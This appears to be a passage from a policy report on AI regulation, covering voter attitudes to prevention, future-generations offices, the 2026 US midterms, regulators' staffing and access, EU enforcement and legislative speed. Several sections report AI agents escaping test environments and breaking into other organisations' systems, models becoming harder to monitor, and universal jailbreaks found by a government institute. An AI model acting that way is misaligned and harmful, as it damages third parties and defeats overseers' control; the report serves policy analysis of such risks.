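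This interest may not last. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but not enough to explain the whole drop.

### What voters want when researchers ask them

Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not opinions, so their results don't show why voters give no credit for preparedness. Voters might not want it, or they might want it but never hear that the government has provided it. Surveys can help separate these explanations.

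In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so matching the median respondent's split would have meant moving much of its disaster budget from relief to preparedness.

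Bechtel and Mannino found no consistent relationship between experience of disasters and how much people wanted to spend on preparedness. This held both for respondents' own accounts of the past ten years and for records of injuries and economic damage in respondents' counties. Patience had a small effect, and the most patient respondents gave about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient.

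The researchers also tested whether information changes people's minds. A randomly chosen group read that preparation greatly reduces damage and that more of it could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, these respondents gave $5.25 million more to preparedness than the $44.4 million given by a group that had not read this. In a second experiment, respondents considered a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. On a scale that runs to 100, support averaged about 63 if the dam cost $14 million and about 68 if it cost $2 million. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly to both experiments.

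These effects are small. The Katrina figure is an unusually strong argument for preparedness, yet it shifted only about a twentieth of the budget. Personal experience had no effect, which is some reason to doubt that people harmed by an AI accident would start to demand prevention. But most of the Californians who voted for levees had only seen Katrina on the news. A disaster that the whole country watches may change policy more than one experienced locally, at least for a year or two.

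Officials may also be mistaken about what voters want. In *Legislators Do Not Harness Voter Support for Disaster Preparedness* (2022), Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor told respondents how much their state spent on disaster preparedness and relief, how much other states spent on average, and how much damage past disasters had done. According to *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), respondents wanted about six times as much spending on both. State legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative brief based on the study, concludes that legislators could improve their chances of re-election by funding preparedness. That may be optimistic, because wanting more spending on both does not show what respondents would give up to get it.

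Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and another 2,104 in 2023, and warned them that extra spending might require higher taxes. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. Respondents still favoured prevention after reading ten arguments for relief. Priorities were similar in the second survey, though support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale.

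The same researchers then described a governor running for re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention, or refused to do so. Two further versions described the same choice about relief. Spending more on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

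Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes, since a hypothetical governor cannot raise anyone's taxes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures solely about disaster preparedness to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all such referendums over a similar period. The sample is small, and some of these votes followed a recent disaster. Still, Americans have often agreed to pay for disaster preparedness when they could vote on it.

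These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's if voters reward only the prevention they hear about. Gilens and colleagues told every respondent what the governor had done, information that voters rarely have before a real election. Healy and Malhotra's finding that large projects won no more votes than small ones counts somewhat against this explanation. But they did not measure news coverage, and even a large project can go unreported.

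If this explanation is right, officials neglect prevention partly because they misjudge voters, and better information could correct that. Polls have repeatedly found that large majorities want AI safety rules, so officials already have that information, but they lack a way to get credit for a rule when nobody notices that it worked.

Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews examined another possible cause of short-sightedness in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), using an experiment that varied how soon a policy's benefits would arrive. People valued the benefits less if they came later, but the researchers found little evidence that impatience was the reason. Much of the effect came from uncertainty, because people doubted that the policy would work as predicted over so many years and that later politicians would keep to it. In a later experiment by the same researchers, which Bechtel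 and Mannino describe, support for long-term reforms depended on how much people trusted the public bodies that would carry them out.

The evidence on trust is mixed. Bechtel and Mannino found no relationship between general political trust and support for preparedness, and Gilens and colleagues found that even distrustful people preferred prevention to relief. Doubts about a particular promise may matter more than distrust of politicians in general. Such doubts are often reasonable. Congress, for example, cut back the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits after people had relied on them. A legislature could reduce doubts about an AI law by making the law harder to abandon. New York has partly done this by making large developers share the cost of the office that supervises them, so the office depends less on the annual budget.

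### Electoral rules and secure governments

Democracies sometimes accept costs long before the benefits arrive. In 1983 Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, with the first increases due 17 years later. In 1997 Canada began raising pension contributions from under 6 per cent of covered earnings to 9.9 per cent, to build a fund for later generations. Jacobs compared pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011). He concluded that politicians accept short-term costs for long-term benefits if they feel reasonably safe from voters' anger, expect the policy to benefit society, and can overcome opposition from the groups that would have to pay.

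Electoral rules affect how safe politicians feel. Under proportional representation, a party that loses 3 per cent of the national vote loses about 3 per cent of the seats. Where the leading candidate in each district wins, a party whose vote falls by that much can lose dozens of close contests. In 2024 Britain's Labour Party won 63 per cent of the seats with 34 per cent of the vote, and a fairly small swing could reverse such a result. A government in this position has more reason to avoid upsetting voters.

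In *Institutions, Climate Change, and the Foundations of Long-Term Policymaking* (2022), Jared Finnegan argued that proportional electoral rules make it easier for governments to impose the costs of climate policy on consumers. Imposing costs on industry is easier where governments regularly bargain with employers' organisations and trade unions, because companies can accept a costly policy in return for compensation and have reason to expect the agreement to last. Finnegan found that rich democracies with both proportional rules and this kind of bargaining had more demanding climate policies.

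Most of the countries with both are in northern Europe and share much else, including capable civil services and high levels of trust, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of electoral rules. Finnegan's *Changing Prices in a Changing Climate* (2023) measures how secure a government is, which can change from one election to the next. He examined petrol taxes in rich democracies from 1988 to 2013 and found that governments set them higher when they faced less electoral competition. Petrol taxes are a demanding test because drivers see the price every time they fill up.

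British fuel duty is one example. Labour won a majority of 179 seats in 1997 and soon raised the annual increase in the duty to 6 per cent above inflation. It ended the automatic increases in 1999, after complaints about fuel prices. No chancellor raised the duty from 2011 to 2025, a period that included two governments led by a party without a majority.

Unlike a petrol tax, requirements for AI safety plans and outside tests impose costs mainly on a few companies, which have money but almost no votes. A government therefore needs little electoral security to adopt them. It would need more for a long pause in development, because voters would bear some of the cost. Finnegan's point about bargaining is more relevant to the laws legislatures are now considering. A government can easily bargain with a handful of AI developers, but unless unions or other groups also take part, the result may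 be regulatory capture.

Electoral security does not necessarily make politicians far-sighted. It leaves them free to act for the future or to do nothing. Most members of the US House of Representatives hold safe seats, yet Congress has passed no frontier AI law.

### Offices that speak for the future

Some parliaments have tried to plan further ahead by appointing someone to represent people who cannot vote yet. Wales has gone furthest among current examples. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and created a commissioner to advise them and review what they do. A public body must respond to the commissioner's recommendations and give its reasons if it rejects them, but the commissioner cannot overrule it.

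The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a plan for a motorway around Newport costing about £1.6 billion. A public inquiry had supported the road, but in 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it. Howe's opposition may have influenced him, though he also gave the cost as a reason, and environmental groups had campaigned against the road for years. The Act has been less useful in court. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let opponents of a school closure rely on it, because she considered its duties too general for individuals to enforce.

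Finland's Committee for the Future, which parliament set up in 1993 and made permanent in 2000, is older and has less power. Its 17 members are all members of parliament. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on long-term issues and the committee replies. The committee also studies the effects of new technology. It rarely handles legislation and cannot block any, so it would be hard to name a law that exists because of it. Its main achievement may be that it makes ministers publish their thinking about the distant future and gets members of every large party to spend several years discussing it.

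Israel gave its office more power but closed it sooner. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. He could demand information from public bodies and give an opinion on bills, and a committee had to allow him reasonable time to prepare it. This let him delay legislation, which is a strong threat near the end of a session. Members of the Knesset complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. They did not replace Shoham when his term ended in 2006, and they abolished the post in 2010.

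Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as its first commissioner for future generations in 2008. He investigated complaints from citizens, mostly about the environment, and could call on a company or public body to stop doing serious damage. In 2012, a new constitution merged his office with those of the other specialised ombudsmen. A deputy ombudsman took over his work with less independence and weaker powers, and Fülöp resigned that year.

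The Israeli and Hungarian offices ended for different reasons. Israeli politicians disliked their office in particular, whereas Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, was weakening independent institutions of many kinds. But both offices could obstruct people in power, and both depended on those people to exist. The Welsh and Finnish bodies have little power beyond giving advice, which may be why they have survived.

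Four cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that an authority able to halt the release of a popular AI model would need some protection from politicians, whom it would annoy far more than the Finnish committee ever has. That protection could be fixed terms for its leaders, its own income, or support from voters who would notice if the authority disappeared.

### The midterm elections of 2026

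American voters had a chance to influence AI policy in the midterm elections of November 2026. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three states have many data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, and the winning candidates had taken a hard line against these centres. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups favouring faster AI development spent heavily but struggled to turn the money into victories.

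Voters also directly approved 40 of 41 local and state measures restricting data centres and related construction, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. These included a ban on building data centres in Ohio, a 180-day pause in Maine, and a ban on one type of battery storage in Kansas.

More than half of voters in the 2026 elections called data centres a major factor, but other issues mattered more, according to exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*. Large majorities opposed having a data centre built in their community. Most Republicans did too, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A separate exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in closely contested races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats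 gained edge on data center* (2026). The campaign group Climate Power, which had an interest in the result, publicised that poll.

It is harder to establish whether voters were thinking about distant risks or present costs. Electricity bills were an obvious present cost. The Washington think tank Brookings reports that average electricity rates rose by 7.1 per cent in 2025. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by Fortune (2025). By then state legislatures were considering many proposals to stop households from paying to connect data centres to the grid.

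The article in Talking Points Memo has the most direct evidence on voters' motives. Its authors, who are survey researchers, questioned 1,000 American adults in August 2026 and found that 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. They asked people to explain this in their own words:

| Reason for opposition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 28% |
| Worse quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
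| Distrust of AI and the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Electricity bills came last on this list, so it is too simple to say that Americans were voting mainly about the price of electricity. But most of the reasons still concern harm that is nearby and happening now. One respondent who worried about the environment feared that a data centre would drain the region's water. Distrust of AI is the only reason that could include catastrophic risk, and it could just as easily mean worries about jobs, fraud or children. One respondent who distrusted AI did want it "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale.

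The exit polls offer somewhat more evidence that attitudes to AI itself contribute to opposition to data centres. According to CBS News, most voters think AI does more harm than good, and those voters oppose local data centres, while people who expect AI to help society are more open to them. In the states CBS News examined, majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas opposed local data centres. If only noise and water mattered, people's opinions of AI should have had little to do with their views on data centres. But people who were angry about a nearby data centre may have come to think worse of AI as a result.

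The effect on votes is also uncertain. In the August survey, 48 per cent of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres, but the link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. Even so, a single survey cannot show whether the issue changed anyone's vote or whether people adopted the position of a candidate they already liked.

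The midterms therefore fit Healy and Malhotra's account fairly well. Voters punished the building of data centres, which they could see, and candidates noticed, but voters cannot see a company skip a safety test. The election has given politicians a reason to pay attention to AI, which they largely lacked when Tabarrok wrote in 2024, but not yet much reason to regulate how companies develop it. A governor can satisfy most of these voters by refusing a building permit or making data centres pay for their own power lines, and neither measure requires a developer to find out whether its next model is dangerous.

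## Whether regulators have the staff, skills and access they need

To enforce a strong law on AI development, a regulator must be able to read a developer's safety plan, judge whether the tests behind it were sound, and find out what the company left out. This requires specialists whom developers also want to hire, and access to models and records that developers control.

### Staff and budgets

The EU's AI Office has the widest powers over frontier developers. It had 145 staff in late July 2026, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Of these, 38 worked on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The other teams do things like promoting European AI research.

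Counts of the safety team vary a little, probably because people joined and left between counts. Stan (2026) put it at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the team had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds.

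Soares reported that the Commission had proposed adding 38 people to the Office, but that the proposal still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The new staff had therefore not arrived, although an AP report on 31 July described the EU as expanding the Office by that number. The existing safety team also had 38 people, but this is a coincidence.

CSIS's count suggests that about 18 models exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or roughly two safety team staff per model. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reported that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase its enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Such estimates come mostly from people who want stronger enforcement. Even if the EU approved all 38 new posts and gave them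 all to the safety team, the team would have only about half the staff these advocates think it needs.

The Office has so few people that it has to choose which work to neglect. Touzet, a policy researcher at the think tank SaferAI, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned against devoting all its resources to cybersecurity and loss of control, Dagens PS reported. According to Mondaq, the Office also enforces copyright duties and supervises some AI systems built on the models, such as those made by the same company as the underlying model. National authorities handle most other systems.

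The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has far less money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. A broader draft he published with a Democratic colleague the same month would provide $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

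California has not created an AI regulator. Under SB 53, developers report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, whose main work is preparing for fires, floods and earthquakes. The attorney general can sue, and the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions. None of the three specialises in AI or has a right under the law to test a model. New York does have an AI office, DIGIT, which the large developers pay for.

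| Body | Size | Power over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 staff, 38 of them in the AI safety team (July 2026) | Can demand documents, test models, order a recall and impose fines |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million (fiscal 2026) | None, because developers cooperate voluntarily |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff (2025) | None, because developers cooperate voluntarily |
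| California | No dedicated agency | Receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for comparison | About 2,800 staff and $944 million (fiscal 2024) | None over AI, but can license, inspect and shut down reactors |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends about $10 million for each of the 94 operating power reactors it oversees, which is as much as CAISI has for all its work on AI. The per-reactor figure is somewhat too high, because the Commission's budget also covers regulating fuel plants and the radioactive materials that hospitals and factories use. The Commission has full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant, while no AI regulator has anyone stationed inside a developer. It also recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates.

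Developers' resources are larger still. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. At that rate, CAISI's whole annual budget would cover stock awards for about seven employees. Testing is also expensive. The model access that METR got free for its Hugging Face investigation would have cost CAISI 4 per cent of its annual budget.

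### Whether agencies carry out the AI laws they already have

Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho measured what American agencies had done with earlier AI laws in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). They chose the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders that President Trump had issued in his first term, and went about it in two steps:

1. They read the three texts line by line and listed 45 actions that agencies had to take. They then searched public records for evidence of each one.
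2. They checked up to 220 agencies, one by one, for documents that the orders required agencies to publish, such as a list of the ways each agency used AI.

Researchers could confirm that agencies had carried out fewer than 40 per cent of the 45 requirements. Nearly half of the agencies had not published a list of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. In an earlier version of the research, they found that 88 per cent of the agencies they examined had not published a plan describing their legal authority to regulate AI. This failure is the most relevant to frontier developers because an agency that has not worked out its powers is unlikely to use them.

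The researchers could see only what agencies had made public, and some agencies may have done the work without posting it, so the true rate was probably higher. But most of the duties in the study were modest. It is much easier for an agency to list its own software than to judge whether a company's model could help someone build a weapon.

Later audits give a mixed picture. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 20 of 23 large agencies had reported AI uses, about 1,200 in total, but only five of the 20 had provided complete lists. In September 2024 it found that agencies had met all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it examined from President Biden's executive order on AI. The White House had set short deadlines and monitored them closely. This suggests that the earlier failures came partly from leaders' lack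 of interest, which more staff would not have fixed. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The GAO's report of October 2026 on the Defense Department is less encouraging. By February, the office overseeing the department's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April, the department had completed 35 of the 64 efforts in its own plan, or 55 per cent. This does not show an improvement on the 2023 study's figure, because the GAO could question officials, while Lawrence and her colleagues relied on public documents.

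These audits mostly cover how governments manage their own AI, which is different from regulating a company, but they weaken any argument that relies on a government doing what its laws require. The Pentagon, for example, left seven of ten posts empty even though it had money, a plan and legal authority over its own staff.

### What the British institute can do

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can recruit people who understand frontier AI. It began with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said freedom from much of the civil service's bureaucracy let it act like "great startups within government". It has advertised research posts at up to £145,000 a year, which is high for a British official but about an eighth of the average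 OpenAI stock award, so a government does not have to match the companies' pay to attract good researchers.

The Institute has used these people to measure things that outsiders could otherwise learn only from the companies. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), its researchers built a simulated corporate network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to reach the final target. They tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, giving each the same amount of computation. On average, the oldest model completed 1.7 steps and the newest completed 9.8. In April 2026, the Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

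The simulated networks had no staff defending them, so these results do not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. But they come from repeated runs of the same test, and they showed ministers how quickly the danger was growing. In August 2026, the Institute also published a report on AI agents that took unauthorised actions, the kind of behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face.

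The Institute's testing of safeguards may be even more useful to a regulator. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it reported finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets around a model's refusals, in every system it tested. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find such a method for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. A regulator with this skill can tell a company that its safeguards fail and recognise when they improve.

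Leung argued in 2018 that states lacked the expertise to lead, but the Institute shows that governments can build expertise. Ministers created a competent testing body within about two years by paying well and letting it hire quickly. CAISI has produced useful work on a much smaller budget. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier to misuse than the leading American models. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without permission because the company publishes them for anyone to download.

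The British institute can measure what a model does in a test, but neither it nor the developers can yet establish that a model is safe. Britain also has expertise but no legal power. The EU has that power but finds it hard to recruit experts, and it competes with Britain for them. Transformer found that at least two of the AI Office's staff had moved to the British institute in a single year.

An AI regulator needs people who can question a particular claim about a particular AI model, and a large staff with general experience would not make up for lacking them. Forty such specialists may achieve more than several hundred generalists. The FAA had thousands of aviation safety employees when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, yet it did not understand the aircraft's new software.

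### What the EU has asked for

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand any information it needs to check whether a model provider complies with the AI Act. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines, according to Mondaq. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Under Article 92, it can request access through the interfaces customers use or through other technical means, including the source code. The Office can also interview a company's employees during an investigation, AP reported.

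Within a month, the AI Office had used its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers, so he was well placed to know when the letters arrived. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had been sent that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* quoted.

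There were two kinds of request. One went to some developers of the most advanced models and asked how they:

- protect their models, both physically and against cyberattack, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them
- give outside evaluators access to their models, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- monitor the use of a model after release.

The other dealt with copyright and training data, and the Office seems to have asked about this at most of the more than 30 companies that received requests. Many had published little or nothing about the data they used. The Office therefore devoted much of its effort in the first round of enforcement to a subject that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

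Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This is a sensible way to save staff time, but outsiders cannot check what a company disclosed in those conversations. A company that ignores a request receives a second one and can then face a fine.

In October, Virkkunen announced that the EU AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to incidents that summer in which agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

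On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were responsible. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

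Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents to the Office, as the Act requires. But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was partly because companies do not always know what their agents are doing, in which case they cannot report it.

By early December, the Office had not publicly opened a formal case against either company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that the Commission intended to open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already complained that enforcement was not at the level he wanted. Four months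 is a short time for an EU investigation, but AI develops so quickly that the models that broke into Hugging Face may be out of date before the Commission reaches a decision.

### Whether the Act covers models under test

A legal dispute may limit what the Commission can demand. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reported that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, argue that this exemption leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments.

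The Commission disagrees. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said it would not apply the rules while a model stays inside its test environment, but that the Act applies once the model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another route, treating the escapes as evidence that the companies had assessed the risks badly.

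If the courts accept the Commission's reading, the Commission can investigate an escape after it has caused damage, but cannot supervise the tests that lead to one. The exemption also covers companies' internal use of models before release, on which New York requires regular reports. Hiring more inspectors in Brussels would not solve this, because they would have no clear right to inspect the tests or the internal use.

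### Checking what companies declare

The strictest duties in the EU's Act also depend on companies' own statements. A provider estimates how much computation it has used to train a model and must notify the Commission if the total passes the Act's upper threshold. It then runs its own risk assessment and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, three advocacy groups and some researchers asked EU leaders to develop ways to check such claims, including those about computation and test results.

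The first information requests do not solve this problem, since they rely on a company's description of its own conduct. The risk of a fine for a false answer gives the company a reason to be truthful only if the Office could discover that the answer was false. An official with no other source of information can only compare the company's documents with one another.

The Commission is setting up its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models so that it does not have to rely on providers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can consult a scientific panel of 60 experts, including Yoshua Bengio, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. It has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models. The whistleblower channel may be the cheapest of these measures and one of the most valuable,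 because an employee knows what a company has left out of its reports.

Private auditors could do some of the checking, as Illinois will require, but somebody in government still has to judge whether the auditors are any good.

### What more money would not fix

More money would solve several of these problems by letting the AI Office hire more people and CAISI pay for more tests. The amounts are small for governments of this size. The $100 million a year that Obernolte considers necessary for CAISI is about a ninth of what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends. Increasing CAISI's resources has support in both parties, and Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that it could use more.

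Pay is harder to change because it depends on rules as well as budgets. Dagens PS reported that the EU's fixed salary scales slow the AI Office's hiring. A larger budget alone would not let the office offer any one researcher more. US law also caps the salaries of ordinary civil servants, at $195,200 in 2025. Kratsios hopes to recruit experts for temporary "tours of duty" instead. This could work for testing, but experts who expect to return to a laboratory may hesitate to offend it, and the government loses knowledge each time one leaves.

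A legal right of access costs almost nothing, but only a legislature can grant it. The UK institute already has the staff to use such a right. Parliament could require developers to submit their models for testing before release in Britain. Without that law, a bigger budget would not give the institute any more access if a company refused. CAISI is in the same position.

Regulators with a legal right to examine a model may still not get access if another government controls it. The EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, one of the models that the United States restricted, according to La Gazette France. A European official who spoke anonymously expected this to happen again. The EU can threaten to keep a company out of its market, but that threat is weak when the company has not yet offered the model there or when its own government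 forbids it to do so.

Governments would also need to be willing to use the resources they have, because an office with 160 staff would achieve little if its political leaders were afraid to impose fines. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, and the groups she works with urged the Commission to impose penalties where justified.

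Nobody, including the developers, can yet inspect a model and establish what it will do in conditions that no test has covered. This is the hardest gap for regulators to fill. A public institute that pays well can contribute to research on this, as Britain's does. Until that research succeeds, an inspector with unlimited access could confirm that a company had followed its safety plan and still not know whether the plan was good enough.

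## Whether lawmaking can keep up with AI

One of Leung's reasons for wanting companies to lead was that laws soon go out of date. Researchers can now use legislative records and tests of AI models to estimate the size of this pacing problem.

### How long AI laws take

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | First applied | Enforceable from | Months from proposal to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 63 |
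| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 12 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |

The European figure overstates how long the EU spent on frontier AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. The Parliament and the member states added the rules during negotiations and agreed on the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. The Commission could enforce them 32 months later. Much of that delay was deliberate, since the Act gave companies time to prepare and then barred the Commission from imposing fines for another year. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

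California's figure understates how long the state took to regulate frontier AI. Wiener introduced a broader bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it that September. Counting from SB 1047's introduction, California took 23 months to bring a frontier AI law into force, and that law was much weaker than the original bill.

China was the fastest by far. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules less than five months after ChatGPT's release. After taking comments for a month, it issued the final version with six other agencies in July 2023. The agencies could move quickly because their measures need no vote in a legislature. A general AI law, which the State Council put on its legislative plan in 2023, had still not passed two years later. The 2023 measures deal mainly with the content chatbots produce for the public. They exempt systems that an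 organisation develops but does not offer to the public, so they would not apply to a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory.

Democratic governments can also act within weeks when the executive already has the power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Whether a legislature has to agree therefore explains more of the gap between China's four months and Europe's 63 than elections do.

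American states pass many AI laws, though few deal with frontier models. A trade group's economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A law passed early may never apply. Colorado adopted an act on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending in May 2024, postponed it, and replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before the original's main duties took effect.

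### How fast the models change

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this length at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026.

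Sixteen hours is 960 minutes, or roughly 270 times GPT-4's figure. That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months. If the pace had been constant, the task length would have grown by these amounts while governments worked:

- a little less than twofold during China's four months
- about sixfold during the year that SB 53 took
- about 140-fold between the EU's agreement on its threshold and the start of enforcement.

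These multiples are rough. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure for Mythos could be much higher. A correction to METR's method in March 2026 lowered some recent models' results by up to 20 per cent, but an error of that size would hardly change the comparison. More importantly, a model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and its horizon is much shorter if it has to succeed four times out of five. The tasks also come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have results that a computer can score, while much other work is messier.

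How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends on what it refers to, so the 140-fold increase does not measure how outdated the EU's rules were when enforcement began.

### Rules that date slowly

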